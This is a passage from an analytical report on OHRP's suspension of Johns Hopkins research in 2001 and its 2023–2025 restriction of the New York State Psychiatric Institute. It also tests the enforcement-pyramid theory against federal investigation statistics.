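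OHRP praised the board members' "sincere commitment" and the long hours that the chairs and staff worked.

Some of these faults had no bearing on Roche's death. For example, the missing minutes were from the School of Medicine's boards, but a Bayview board had reviewed the asthma study. OHRP cited these faults because it was judging the whole institution. Ernest Prentice, a University of Nebraska official who also advised OHRP on compliance, told PBS that the office had halted the programme "not necessarily because of the unfortunate death", but because of the deficiencies it then found. He said he had been on ten such inspections and that 20% had ended in a shutdown.

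### Would a proper meeting have caught the danger?

Under Hopkins's procedures, all members of the review board received each new protocol and sent in written comments. An executive subcommittee considered the comments, and the chair or a deputy had to put any significant question to the researcher in writing. The full board then voted once to approve everything the subcommittee had passed.

The FDA (2001) inspected the Bayview board over the summer and found that its minutes for 18 January 2000 recorded 11 members present but 12 voting to approve 41 studies. The FDA (2001) also found that a School of Medicine board had approved 26 protocols in a single vote in December 2000 after discussing three of them.

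The asthma study came before the Bayview board at its meeting on 18 September 2000. Two members had already asked in writing whether hexamethonium had investigational new drug status, the FDA clearance that researchers normally need to test an unapproved drug. A third asked how old the chemical was, and how anyone would determine its potency if it was old. Another asked what the usual dose was and why Togias had chosen his. The FDA found no record that the board had sent any of these questions to Togias in writing. Six members noted that they had not received the consent form.

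The best reason to think a real discussion could have saved Roche is that the members had already asked good questions, which somebody would have had to answer at a proper meeting. The question about the FDA was probably the most important. According to Relias Media's *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded*, Togias and the IRB believed he didn't need to apply to the FDA, since he was studying how lungs work, not testing a treatment, and hexamethonium had long been an approved drug. David Lepay, an FDA adviser, disagreed. He told Bren (2001), who wrote for the FDA's magazine, that the agency would have reviewed the toxicity data and required a consent form that warned of unknown risks.

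Steven Belknap, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Illinois, was less sure that an application would have helped. In Relias Media's *Public says no such thing as too much regulation*, he argued that it would have saved Roche if the FDA had refused permission, but not if the agency had granted it. He also thought the FDA's guidance was unclear and that OHRP should focus on the competence of investigators instead of punishing institutions. His argument about the application overlooks the consent form. Even if the FDA had allowed the study, Roche might have declined to inhale an unapproved drug after reading a warning about it.

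There are stronger reasons to doubt that a meeting would have been enough. The board could have discussed only the evidence that somebody had found, and some of the evidence had never been published. At a meeting in September 2000, the board also could not have considered the first volunteer's cough in April 2001. The cough was perhaps the clearest warning anyone had, and the board would have learned of it only if the researchers had reported it.

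Hopkins's meetings after the suspension also suggest that discussion alone does not guarantee careful review. OHRP read the minutes and set out its concerns in a letter of 3 October 2001 (OHRP (2001) sent it in reply to the university's first progress report). By now the boards were discussing studies one at a time, but:

- A School of Medicine board approved a study on 24 July although the researcher had told it "you don't have the whole protocol". One member thought the consent form was inaccurate but "not worth holding up the study to fix".
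- On 23 July a board approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist in the room. The chair remarked, "I wish we had an oncologist here."
- At the same day's meeting, a researcher who did not belong to the board apparently added a study to the end of the agenda and acted as its main reviewer. No member had seen the documents, and the board approved it.
- In August a board made little comment on a plan to pay $600–700 to participants in a study of cocaine craving, though the money might have put undue pressure on drug users to take part.

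These boards were working in a great hurry, so they may not show what a normal meeting would have achieved. The Bayview board did better, and OHRP singled out its reviews after the suspension for praise, though it also found that one of the board's main reviewers had admitted to not yet reading an updated protocol. A proper meeting in September 2000 would probably have improved Roche's chances, mostly by forcing someone to consult the FDA, but it would not have protected her from a researcher who altered the solution and did not report a volunteer's illness.

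### The order of 19 July

The suspension covered seven institutions that shared one assurance. They included the schools of medicine and nursing, the Johns Hopkins Hospital, Bayview, the Applied Physics Laboratory and a research centre of the National Institute on Aging, which is part of the NIH. The School of Public Health and the main Homewood campus were exempt, according to Gitlin.

The order covered about 2,400 studies and 15,000 patients and volunteers. Hopkins received more NIH money than any other medical school, and $277 million of its funding in the previous year was for research on people, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. Bren reported that the university also agreed to suspend FDA-regulated research that the government did not fund.

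The usual exception applied to people already enrolled. OHRP allowed new volunteers to join only in "extraordinary cases" that it had approved in advance, and it expected few requests. Hopkins had until 10 August to list every suspended federally supported study, identify those in which enrolled participants would continue, and explain how it had decided.

OHRP set three conditions for considering reinstatement:

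1. Hopkins had to produce satisfactory plans to correct every fault in the letter. These had to include a full-meeting review of all studies that did not qualify for expedited review.
2. It had to plan a restructuring of its system for protecting participants, with more IRBs, more chairs and a stronger commitment from the institution.
3. It also needed a plan to teach the rules to all its IRB members, IRB staff and researchers, at once and on a continuing basis.

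All three conditions required Hopkins to submit plans. Hopkins did not have to show that any of the plans worked before OHRP would consider restoring the assurance, which made a quick reinstatement possible.

### Hopkins's objections and OHRP's reply

Hopkins called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous". Its spokeswoman, Joann Rodgers, said that OHRP had acted "in utter disregard of patients' health and potentially of life". Miller complained that a new agency had taken "draconian measures" against an institution that had run clinical trials for more than a century with only one death of a healthy volunteer. He dismissed many of the criticisms as "bureaucratic". Maryland's two senators asked the Secretary of HHS, Tommy Thompson, to hold off until Hopkins could explain itself. Miller also contacted Thompson.

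The charge of endangering patients was partly unfair, because the suspension made an exception for people already enrolled. It was more justified for patients about to join a trial of a treatment they could not get elsewhere. Miller's figure of one death in a century doesn't show that the university's review boards were doing their job, because deaths of healthy volunteers are rare anywhere. The figure also excluded patients, who were the subjects of much of the university's research. Bill Hall, a spokesman for OHRP, answered the charge of bureaucracy by saying, "This is not a paper-pushing procedure. This is about protecting people's lives."

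The more detailed argument was over items 8 and 9, the findings that the boards did not properly discuss most new studies or conduct meaningful yearly reviews. Hopkins had largely conceded the faults in the asthma study, and its own investigators had said the board should not have approved the consent form. But in a letter of 21 July it disputed both wider findings. It argued that its pre-meeting process identified and documented every relevant issue, and added that one member of OHRP's inspection team had seemed to favour executive subcommittees.

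In the reinstatement letter of 22 July, OHRP (2001) refused to change either finding. It did not object to subcommittees themselves, but said its team had "unanimously found" that Hopkins used them to pre-empt full-board review of most research. Its inspection also did not support the claim that the process identified every issue. OHRP acknowledged that the regulations set no deadline for writing minutes, but still considered a delay of more than nine months unacceptable.

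The FDA's inspections support OHRP on item 8. If the pre-meeting process had worked as Hopkins described, Togias would have received the questions about hexamethonium, and the Bayview board would have had his answers before it voted.

### The warning of October 2000

Hopkins had a stronger complaint about timing. OHRP had written to the university on 3 October 2000, eight months before Roche died, criticizing its IRBs. Hopkins made changes, including setting up a second group to review protocols, and replied on 28 December. It heard nothing more until the suspension almost seven months later. Miller said the university had assumed that its reply had settled the matter, and found it "a little bit surprising" to learn otherwise from a suspension.

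OHRP's defence was rather weak. It wrote that matters raised in such a report "remain open" until it responds, and that it responds to all reports in writing. It conceded that the December report appeared to reveal deficiencies in the yearly reviews, but said it could not judge how serious they were until it visited, which was a good reason to visit sooner. OHRP was also slow to give its findings on another Hopkins report, about a study of acute respiratory distress syndrome. The university sent that report on 30 October 2000, and OHRP (2002) gave its findings on 4 February 2002.

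Five of the 31 items in the suspension letter repeated advice that OHRP had given Hopkins in October. OHRP had said that yearly reviews must be "substantive and meaningful" and that board members with a conflict of interest should leave the room for the vote. It had also recommended changes to the standard consent form, and better records of why studies qualified for expedited review and of how often boards should review riskier studies.

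A prompt answer alone probably would not have saved Roche. The Bayview board had approved the asthma study on 18 September, two weeks before the October letter, and the study was not yet due for its yearly review when she died. The October points that OHRP repeated did not include its most relevant finding, that boards were approving new studies without discussing them. OHRP said it discovered this only during the three-day visit, by interviewing members and listening to tapes. An inspection in early 2001 might have uncovered the practice and led Hopkins to review its current studies again, including the asthma study. OHRP relied on the institution's written account of itself until a participant died, the weakness that the Inspector General had criticized in OPRR three years earlier.

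### Three days, or thirteen months

OHRP approved Hopkins's plan on 22 July, the day after the university submitted it, and reinstated the assurance. The suspension had lasted three days, one less than Duke's. Hopkins promised to add an IRB at its East Baltimore campus, which would bring the total under the assurance to four. OHRP offered to start training people there as early as the next day.

The speed makes the suspension look more like a signal than a punishment. Miller had predicted on the first day that Hopkins could persuade OHRP to lift the ban "within three or four days", and an agency official had agreed this was possible. If both sides expected from the start that the halt would last only a few days, Hopkins had little reason to fear losing its research programme.

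But the reinstatement came with a restriction, and its terms were severe. Research could resume at once only in two categories:

- low-risk studies that qualified for expedited review and had received it properly;
- other studies that a full board had individually discussed and approved within the past year, with minutes to prove it.

Everything else stayed suspended until a full board had reviewed it. Given OHRP's findings about block votes and missing minutes, few of the riskier studies can have met the second test. PBS NewsHour's *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001) reported that surveys, ultrasounds and studies using blood samples would continue, while riskier work would wait. Bren wrote that OHRP had reinstated "most" studies after three days, which may be correct if most were low-risk. But a trial of a new cancer drug, for example, probably stayed suspended well beyond 22 July.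 In October OHRP was still asking for updates on the review of suspended projects.

On paper, the new terms were broader than the original suspension because they covered all studies under the assurance, not just federally supported research. OHRP was more flexible about people already enrolled. It now let Hopkins decide for all the participants in a trial as a group, without asking OHRP first.

The sanction was meant to produce more careful review, but for a few weeks its terms gave researchers and board members a strong incentive to hurry. The School of Medicine's boards had held 21 meetings in about nine months before the suspension. Hopkins's boards then met on at least eight of the eleven days from 21 to 31 July, which helps to explain the poor reviews that OHRP found in the minutes. OHRP might have avoided some of this by letting Hopkins review the most dangerous studies first and take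 longer over the rest, although that would have kept many trials closed for longer.

Hopkins also had to send OHRP a detailed report every month, with minutes and copies of its new checklists, and the October letter shows that OHRP read them closely. The reports became quarterly that autumn, but the restriction remained. Three OHRP staff returned on 6 June 2002. OHRP (2002) found a "markedly enhanced system" with more boards and staff, and lifted the restriction on 23 August, ending 13 months of federal supervision.

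The halt also hurt Hopkins's reputation in a way that monthly reports could not have. Elaine Freeman, its head of communications, said in PR News' *Hopkins Death Triggers Institutional Crisis* that "the government's response", not only the death, had "created enormous problems" for the university. Hopkins had taken almost three months to answer OHRP's letter of October 2000, but it produced a full corrective plan within two days of losing its assurance. The threat of a longer halt evidently made Hopkins act faster, as it had Duke. But the lasting changes came during the following year, when OHRP could check what Hopkins had done and still suspend it again.

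The FDA took longer to deal with Togias himself. Its warning letter to him over hexamethonium is dated 31 March 2003, according to an FDA list. Miller, who had been "outraged" by the suspension, sounded chastened the following spring when he told Bor of the Baltimore Sun that Roche's death "happened on my watch." OHRP wrote in August 2002 that it should not need to be involved in the matter any further, but it clashed with Hopkins again a few years later over a study of an intensive-care checklist.

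## Case record of the New York State Psychiatric Institute, restricted from 2023 to 2025

OHRP suspended federally funded research at the New York State Psychiatric Institute for 567 days, starting more than 18 months after its inspectors visited. At Johns Hopkins, it had suspended research the day after its inspectors finished their visit. The institute belongs to New York's Office of Mental Health but shares buildings and staff with Columbia University, and Inside Higher Ed called it the flagship site of Columbia's psychiatry department. As at Hopkins, a trial participant had died. But by the time OHRP acted, the researcher who ran the trial had left, his federally funded studies had all stopped, and the institute had paused the rest of its research on people.

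### The L-DOPA trial

Bret Rutherford, a psychiatrist at the institute, planned a trial of L-DOPA, a Parkinson's disease drug that raises dopamine levels in the brain, in older people with depression. He hypothesized that the drug would speed up slowed thinking and movement and so relieve depression. OHRP's restriction letter, *June 23, 2023* (2023), gives the fullest account of the trial. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), part of the NIH, funded it. Rutherford planned to enrol 90 depressed people aged 59 or over whose thinking or walking had slowed. They would be randomly assigned to take L-DOPA or a placebo for eight weeks, and neither they nor the researchers would know which.

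The IRB-approved protocol excluded anyone taking medication for depression, and suitable people were hard to find. Emily Roberts, who managed the trial in its first year, said in Spectrum's *Shake-up at top psychiatric institute following suicide in clinical trial* that in a study like this "you're going to stretch the boundaries of who is eligible".

Rutherford's team took ten participants off the antidepressants they were using when they enrolled. The researchers gradually lowered the dose (a taper) and then waited for the drug to leave the body (a washout). Neither the approved protocol nor the consent form mentioned this, although stopping antidepressants can cause withdrawal symptoms and may raise the risk of suicide.

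One participant was taking antidepressants and mood-stabilizing medication when they signed the consent form. The team tapered the antidepressants, allowed a three-week washout and started the participant on what turned out to be the placebo. The participant then died by suicide. OHRP blacked out the dates in the public letter, so it is unclear how long after the taper the participant died. The IRB learned of the death on 26 July 2021.

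L-DOPA cannot have caused the death, because the participant never received it. Withdrawal, or the loss of a treatment that was helping somewhat, might have contributed. OHRP did not claim that either had, and people with depression also die by suicide while taking their medication. OHRP established that the consent form contained no warning about the taper, and that the IRB never had the chance to ask how the team would keep people safe during it.

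Rutherford told NIMH in August 2021 that tapering was standard in all his clinic's studies. He said his grant application had discussed it, but his team had "inadvertently omitted" it from the summary given to the IRB. If he was right, NIMH had information about a risk in the trial it was funding, and the IRB did not. His explanation also made the institute's position worse, because the clinic's other protocols might have left out tapering too.

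The FDA described the paperwork differently in its warning letter to Rutherford, *Bret R. Rutherford, M.D* (2024), writing that the two protocols it inspected did provide for a taper. People whose antidepressants had failed could join, but only after at least two weeks off the drugs, or longer for drugs that the body clears slowly. The FDA found that nine participants had received the study drug too soon. It blacked out the names of the protocols, so they may not be the ones OHRP examined. The FDA may also have read a fuller plan than the summary the IRB had approved. By either account, the team broke the rules for taking participants off their medication.

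NIMH's auditors later reviewed the files of 45 of the 46 people enrolled in the trial and could not confirm that 41 of them had been eligible. Some or all of the 41 may have been eligible, since a missing record would also have prevented confirmation. But eligibility rules exist partly to exclude people whom a study might harm, and the institute could not show that anyone had applied them properly to these participants.

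### From one trial to the whole institute

The IRB met about the death on 9 August 2021 according to the FDA, or 11 August according to OHRP. It stopped new enrolment in the trial and asked whether the team had tapered anyone else's medication. The institute's report to OHRP on 23 August nevertheless left out the tapering of ten participants. NIMH noticed the gap, asked the institute for more information in September, and took its concerns to OHRP on 26 October.

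On 28 October OHRP told NIMH that the two agencies would inspect the institute together. The next day NIMH suspended research on people under three of Rutherford's other grants, except what current participants needed for their safety. By 23 November the IRB had suspended five of his studies. The joint inspection ran from 29 November to 3 December.

The inspectors found that the internal compliance operation was understaffed. The IRB had fewer analysts than before, and its director was doing work once shared by two directors. Several staff doubted that the institute had assigned enough people to monitor its riskier studies. The official responsible for the assurance had the authority to seek more resources but did not know enough about the workload to judge whether they were needed.

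Other faults might have persisted even with more staff. A researcher who enrolled people in the L-DOPA trial had not realized that the consent form omitted the risks of tapering. IRB members and researchers seemed confused about whether a study could change participants' medication without mentioning it in the protocol or consent form. In another of Rutherford's studies, the IRB noticed the problem and told him to add the taper to both documents. He added it only to the protocol, but the IRB approved the consent form anyway and kept approving versions without the taper at later reviews.

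On 15 December 2021 OHRP widened its investigation to all HHS-funded research at the institute. Over the next few months the institute reported that Rutherford's team had also tapered participants without approval in two earlier studies. In April 2022 the NIH required the institute to hire an outside firm to audit all its NIH-funded research.

Later reports covered problems other than tapering. Between June 2022 and May 2023, the institute told OHRP of breaches in four studies involving four investigators. The investigators had enrolled people who did not meet the criteria or whose eligibility nobody could confirm, or had carried out procedures without the safeguards the IRB required.

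On 12 June 2023 the institute paused all its research on people, regardless of who funded it, except for work that was in participants' best interests. OHRP restricted the institute's assurance 11 days later.

### The order of 23 June 2023

The order was called a restriction, but it stopped all HHS-supported research on people at the institute. The assurance belonged to New York's Department of Mental Hygiene and also covered other bodies, but OHRP applied the restriction only to the institute. Shortly afterwards, the NIH suspended all its grants for research on people there, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital* reported 417 halted studies, citing the New York Times.

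Most of that research had already stopped on 12 June. The federal order mainly removed the institute's authority to restart HHS-funded studies.

The usual exception applied to people already enrolled, but either the investigator and the IRB or a senior official at the institute would decide who qualified. OHRP was relying on people whose judgment it had just criticized. To partly make up for this, it asked for their reasons and wanted participants to know that the institute had made this decision about them, in case they preferred to leave.

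OHRP required eight actions:

1. List every HHS-supported study that the restriction affected.
2. Report which enrolled participants would continue, and why this was in their best interests.
3. Explain how the institute was meeting the clinical needs of people whose studies had stopped, including those who wanted care elsewhere.
4. Describe how it would notify participants, both those continuing and those whose studies had stopped.
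5. Tell OHRP whether it had considered informing people that they had joined a study for which they did not meet the criteria, or that researchers had skipped approved safety procedures.
6. Propose a process for reviewing and restarting studies, with some form of external review and consultation with the IRB, OHRP and the HHS agency funding each study.
7. Notify every federal agency that supported research at the institute.
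8. Submit a plan for an outside review of its whole system for protecting participants, from the IRB's membership to staffing, monitoring and training.

The institute also had to report its progress every six months. The fifth action was surprisingly mild, since OHRP asked only whether the institute had considered telling participants that they had been ineligible. Someone who had stopped taking an antidepressant to join a study would presumably want to know that.

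### How honest audits helped to bring on the sanction

Between the inspection and the restriction, the institute set up an Office of Research Compliance and Integrity with three full-time staff, created a director's post for its participant-protection programme, wrote a policy on taking participants off medication, and required researchers to audit their own work against a written quality plan. The compliance office must have existed by January 2023, when Rutherford told the FDA that it had reviewed his findings on whether participants had come to harm.

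The institution-wide halt therefore can't explain why the institute built a new internal compliance office. The suicide, the federal investigation, the loss of Rutherford's grants and the NIH's demand for an outside audit are more plausible explanations. Fear of a wider halt may also have contributed, but OHRP's account contains no direct evidence of it.

Much of the case for the restriction then came from the extra checking. OHRP said the reports about the four investigators came from the institute's audits and routine monitoring. It also quoted the institute's draft safety proposal of 5 June 2023, in which the institute acknowledged that a year of internal and external monitoring had revealed "significant deficiencies" in how it protected participants. OHRP took this as further confirmation of its concerns, and as a reason to worry that the institute's "overall culture does not promote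 compliance".

A hospital that never checked whether its researchers followed their protocols would have had few such breaches to report to OHRP, even though its participants would have been in at least as much danger. The head of another institution who read the letter might reasonably conclude that good auditing would hurt their institution.

The case doesn't fully support that conclusion, though. An incomplete report in August 2021 led NIMH to call in OHRP. Once the NIH had demanded an outside audit, the institute could not have avoided scrutiny by keeping its own compliance staff weak. OHRP believed that several investigators were still departing from their protocols in mid-2023, a year and a half after the inspection, so it was not punishing the institute for old mistakes that it had confessed and corrected. Nor could it reasonably have left participants exposed to those departures because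 the institute had been candid.

OHRP could still have done more to reward candour. It called the voluntary pause "a commendable start", then imposed a full restriction with no end date. It could have let studies that had passed an audit resume sooner, which would have given researchers and managers a reason to want more auditing.

### The FDA's warnings and the misconduct finding

The FDA was one of two other federal bodies that took action in 2024, while research was still stopped. It had inspected the IRB in early 2023 but did not send its warning letter, *New York State Psychiatric Institute IRB* (2024), until 21 March 2024. The FDA found that the IRB had never told it about the suicide or about several instances of serious noncompliance by investigators. The IRB had written to OHRP itself but left it to the investigators to tell the FDA, so the FDA depended on them to report their own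 noncompliance.

The FDA also found that in June 2019 the IRB had reviewed ten protocols without a nonscientist present, after a lawyer left the meeting early and a biologist took her place. As a remedy, the IRB proposed printing the names of nonscientists in bold on its membership list. The FDA was not satisfied with this or the IRB's other promises, and asked for evidence of training and revised procedures. The institute told The Transmitter, in *FDA describes ‘objectionable conditions’ at New York State Psychiatric Institute*, that it would keep working with the agency.

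The FDA wrote to Rutherford the same day, rejecting his argument that the drug-free period had mainly been meant to protect the data, not the participants. It also noted that the institute, not Rutherford, seemed to have made most of the corrections he listed. Rutherford had told the agency that the study harmed none of the nine participants. He based this on his own review, which the new compliance office and senior officials had then checked.

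In November, the FDA sent a third warning letter, *Richard W. Foltin, Ph.D* (2024), to another researcher at the institute's address. Foltin had sponsored two drug studies that began 10 to 12 months before he submitted the application the FDA requires. Ten people enrolled in that time, and seven received a study drug. He said he had discovered the error himself. The error did not involve Rutherford or antidepressants, so it gives some support to OHRP's view that the faults went beyond one clinic.

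The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the part of HHS that deals with fabricated and falsified research, made the gravest finding against Rutherford, based on the institute's investigation and ORI's own further analysis. ORI concluded in *Bret Rutherford, M.D., New York State Psychiatric Institute* that he had "recklessly" reported in five papers that all participants met the entry criteria. As many as 45 had been taking medication that should have excluded them. The papers also omitted that as many as 40 people had tapered off medication after enrolling. These figures cover several studies, so these 45 participants are not the 45 whose files NIMH audited in the L-DOPA trial.

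Rutherford agreed to go without federal research money for three years from 27 September 2024 and then to work under supervision for another three. Journals retracted three of the papers and corrected the other two, according to The Transmitter's *Former Columbia University psychiatrist committed research misconduct, says federal watchdog*.

The institute also changed leaders during the halt. Its interim director, Helen Blair Simpson, left in July 2023, a month after the restriction began, though her lawyer told Spectrum that her decision had nothing to do with the trial. Joshua Gordon was due to take over in August 2024. He had been director of NIMH, the agency that first took the case to OHRP.

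### How the restriction ended

OHRP wrote to the institute on 15 October 2024 to set out the conditions for lifting the restriction. Some reports, including one by PureSource News, have mistaken this letter for the lifting itself. OHRP and the institute met on 4 November, and OHRP lifted the restriction in a letter of 10 January 2025, which HHS has published. By then the institute had agreed to put every study through a series of checks.

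| Check | Timing | Who does it | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site initiation visit | Before the study enrols anyone | The institute's quality staff, at first with help from the consultants Advarra | An external governance board, which must approve it before recruitment starts |
| First monitoring visit | After the first participant enrols | The institute's staff and an external monitor | An external compliance firm |
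| Second monitoring visit | After the third participant enrols | An external monitor | The same firm |
| Third monitoring visit | Six months after the first participant enrols | An external monitor | The same firm |

The initiation visit compares the researchers' plans with what the IRB approved. The first monitoring visit concentrates on consent and eligibility, and the later two cover everything the study has done so far. If a report worries the compliance firm, the firm can request an immediate halt to enrollment while the governance board investigates.

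These checks fit what went wrong. A visitor who asked the L-DOPA trial team how it would handle someone already on antidepressants would probably have learned about the taper within minutes. More careful reading by the IRB might not have revealed it, because it was not in the protocol. Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, complained to Spectrum in 2023 that ethics boards review protocols without confirming that researchers follow them.

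The schedule is weaker later in a study. The last scheduled visit comes six months after the first participant enrols, whereas the L-DOPA trial had been recruiting for more than two years when the IRB stopped it. The institute told OHRP that its plans were not limited to these visits, so it may monitor long studies for longer.

### Why this halt lasted so much longer than Hopkins's

The contrast between 567 days and three days is somewhat misleading, because many of Hopkins's riskier studies stayed suspended after it got its assurance back. Still, Hopkins could restart its low-risk research almost at once, while the institute could restart none of its HHS-funded studies until it had met OHRP's terms.

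OHRP did not explain the length of the halt in its letters of 2023 and 2025, but the main reason was probably what it required before research could resume. In 2001 it asked Hopkins for satisfactory plans, which the university wrote in two days. In 2023 it told the institute that it would modify or remove the restriction once the eight actions had been "fully executed". Some of those actions were themselves plans, but the institute also had to arrange an outside review of an entire system, which takes far longer than writing a plan for one.

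The faults were also harder to repair than those at Hopkins, where the boards could make up for their poor discussions by meeting again. In New York, several investigators had not followed the protocols the board approved. Reviewing those protocols again would not have shown whether researchers were following them, and OHRP had little confidence in the IRB that would have done the review.

The institute had already lost some of OHRP's trust. It had known the inspectors' main concerns since December 2021, and serious breaches were still coming to light 18 months later. Hopkins had also received a warning before its suspension, but OHRP had never told the university that its reply was inadequate.

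Politics may also have mattered. Hopkins had fought its suspension with help from Maryland's senators. The New York institute, however, had stopped its own research before OHRP did, so it was harder to argue that a halt was unnecessary.

It is unclear how much of the delay OHRP caused. Lisa Buchanan, the former director of its compliance division, said the investigation took up most of the division's time, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Nearly 16 months passed between the restriction and the letter setting out the conditions for lifting it, but the restriction ended less than three months later. Clearer conditions at the start might have shortened the halt, unless the institute needed those 16 months to prepare to meet them.

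### Outside boards take over from the IRB

The institute agreed to rely on one or more external IRBs while it rebuilt its own, whereas the main remedy at Duke and Hopkins was to add IRBs, staff and training. It expected to transfer all existing studies by the end of 2024. In the meantime, its own IRB could handle routine business on paused studies, such as staff changes, but could not review new protocols.

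HHS's published letter of January 2025 also sets terms for the board's return. An external compliance firm first had to assure OHRP that:

- the board's members and staff had completed their training;
- members knew the federal rules well enough to do their job;
- the institute was following its new written procedures;
- it had a way to keep those procedures up to date.

OHRP had checked Hopkins's boards itself, but here it left much of the checking to a firm that the institute had chosen and hired. Such a firm may have more time and staff than OHRP, but it also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with its client. However, a firm that vouched for a bad IRB would risk its reputation with other hospitals.

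When OHRP closed the case on 17 April 2025, it wrote in a letter published by HHS that the institute had moved all its studies to an external IRB, and that the internal IRB had resumed oversight after its members and staff were retrained. It credited the institute with new procedures, the outside compliance firm and several expert appointments. The institute was also changing its assurance, since OHRP had told it to leave the state's before doing HHS-supported research under a different one.

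The internal compliance office grew, the IRB temporarily lost its role, and outsiders gained a say over both. The institute's quality staff make the first visit to each new study, but under the agreed plan they need the external board's approval before recruitment can begin. They are supposed to take over the visits fully once Advarra has trained them, and it is unclear how much outside checking will continue after that. The institute agreed to send OHRP monthly reports until at least December 2026. OHRP said it intended to visit again to see how the changes were working, "resources permitting".

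## Theory and enforcement counts on whether a rarely used sanction deters

Few universities or hospitals will ever have all their research halted. If suspensions strengthen internal compliance offices across the country, they must do so mostly by worrying institutions that are never suspended. The enforcement pyramid is the best-known theory of how a rarely used sanction could have this effect, and federal records allow a rough test of its premises.

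### How the pyramid is supposed to work

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, set out the model in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They started from the fact that some managers in companies follow rules because they think they should, and others only when it is in their interest. If a regulator never goes beyond persuasion, the self-interested managers have little reason to obey. But punishing every breach will alienate managers who were trying to comply, and they may respond by hiding faults and contesting every finding.

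Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended a version of tit for tat, a game theory strategy in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates until the other side cooperates again. Their example pyramid had six levels: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of a licence and permanent loss of it. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company doesn't fix the problem, and comes back down if it does.

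The sanctions at the top of the pyramid affect how companies respond to those at the bottom. A company that ignores a warning letter can expect a fine, then something worse if it still refuses to change. Because the consequences of resisting get worse at each step, companies do best to give in early, and the regulator seldom has to do more than ask. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that regulators with severe sanctions in reserve could be gentler than regulators without them.

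The argument depends on three premises:

1. The regulator finds out about faults, including broken promises to fix them.
2. Companies believe that the regulator would use the gravest sanction.
3. The regulator has milder steps to take first.

Critics mostly attack the second premise. Halting all research at a hospital delays treatment for some patients, idles researchers who did nothing wrong and brings angry calls from members of Congress. If officials are unwilling to do that, hospitals will realize this and ignore the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted this point about agencies that have only one drastic sanction, which is partly why they wanted so many lesser sanctions below it. Another reply is that institutions judge a threat by what they have seen. Once a famous university has lost its assurance, other institutions can no longer assume that officials would never do it. One visible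 use might then be enough to deter them for years, although the theory doesn't include an estimate of how many.

### The steps below suspension

Federal officials were using milder measures well before they suspended Duke. GAO reported in 1996 that OPRR had imposed 17 restrictions on institutions' research from 1990 to mid-1995. Some stopped new enrolment, and others removed certain types of research from the institution's general assurance, so OPRR itself had to review each study's consent form. Institutions usually sent quarterly reports for 12 to 18 months before OPRR lifted a restriction.

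Duke's suspension also followed months of inadequate corrections. Carome called it "certainly something that did not have to happen" in The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999).

Kristina Borror, who later ran OHRP's compliance division, described a similar progression in *No need to panic when OHRP comes a calling* (2004). Most cases ended once the institution had corrected a few problems. OHRP considered sending inspectors if it saw signs of system-wide faults, if such faults might have caused a participant's death, or if it could not establish the facts behind a complaint. It also considered this when an institution had not made the corrections OHRP had asked for, which is when a regulator should escalate under the theory.

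At the lowest level of enforcement, HHS's 2024 procedures let OHRP settle a minor matter, such as inconsistent payments to a participant, by contacting the institution informally. OHRP can also work with a study's sponsor to change an ongoing trial without opening an investigation.

The main gap in OHRP's sanctions is between mild and severe ones, because it cannot fine anyone. It can require training and reports, which are a fairly small burden on an institution, or stop research, which is a heavy one. Partial restrictions fill some of the gap.

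The FDA's record suggests that a regulator can achieve a lot with sanctions from the middle of the enforcement pyramid. Between January 1993 and November 1995, according to GAO, the FDA sent institutions 31 warning letters about IRBs that oversaw drug research. It barred these boards from approving new studies, admitting new participants to existing ones, or both, until they had corrected their faults. The FDA had never needed to disqualify an IRB, its most severe sanction against a board. About 60 times, institutions had disbanded a board themselves after the FDA found serious faults.

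Those 60 closures are weaker evidence than they look, because in most cases the studies the board had approved were already over and the institution gave up little. FDA officials, researchers and drug company representatives told GAO that the agency's oversight made people follow the rules, but they all had a stake in the system they were describing. The FDA was also much better placed than OPRR to find faults. It issued the results of an average of 158 inspections of drug-research IRBs a year, while OPRR handled most of its cases by telephone and letter.

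### How much OHRP finds out

OHRP has become much less likely to open a formal investigation when somebody alleges a breach. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *OHRP Generally Conducted Its Compliance Activities Independently* (2017), a review requested by Congress, gives yearly figures from 2000 to 2015. Grouped into four-year periods, they show that most of the decline had happened by 2008.

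| Years in which OHRP received the allegations | Allegations | Formal investigations opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 487 | 195 | 40% |
| 2004–2007 | 522 | 92 | 18% |
| 2008–2011 | 505 | 29 | 6% |
| 2012–2015 | 456 | 22 | 5% |

OHRP's staff have explained the decline in several ways. Some of their reasons come from the Inspector General's interviews, and others from Weil, Rooney, McNeilly and colleagues (2010), in *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters*, three of whom worked in OHRP's compliance division:

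- OHRP had limited resources and wanted to use investigations to settle broad questions of policy.
- When a complaint concerned a study at many sites, OHRP investigated only the lead institution and sent copies of its findings to the others.
- It resolved more complaints informally. After one complaint, about a surgeon who had performed experimental operations without IRB approval, the institution made him take more training and withdraw a publication.
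- It began to refer cases to the FDA when the FDA regulated the research and HHS had not paid for it.
- Fewer institutions were extending their assurances to research that HHS did not fund. More than 90% of a sample of large institutions had once done so, but only about 74% still did.
- Institutions might have been breaking the rules less often, although Weil and colleagues said they had no data to show this.

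Jurisdiction clearly explains part of the decline, because the share of allegations that OHRP said it had no power to investigate rose from 10% in 2006 to 54% in 2015. But it can't explain all of it. Even if 54% of the allegations in every year from 2012 to 2015 had been outside its jurisdiction, OHRP would have investigated only about one in ten of the rest. In 2000 to 2003 it investigated four in ten of all allegations, including those outside its jurisdiction.

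Carome, who had moved to the advocacy group Public Citizen by the time the figures came out, found the other reasons unconvincing. In *Enforcement of Federal Regulations for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), he argued that some of the worst breaches, such as research without consent, raise no broad policy question. He also pointed out that a formal investigation already begins with a letter to the institution, so contacting the institution directly was hardly an alternative. In his view, OHRP had told researchers that there was "little chance" it would formally investigate even serious violations.

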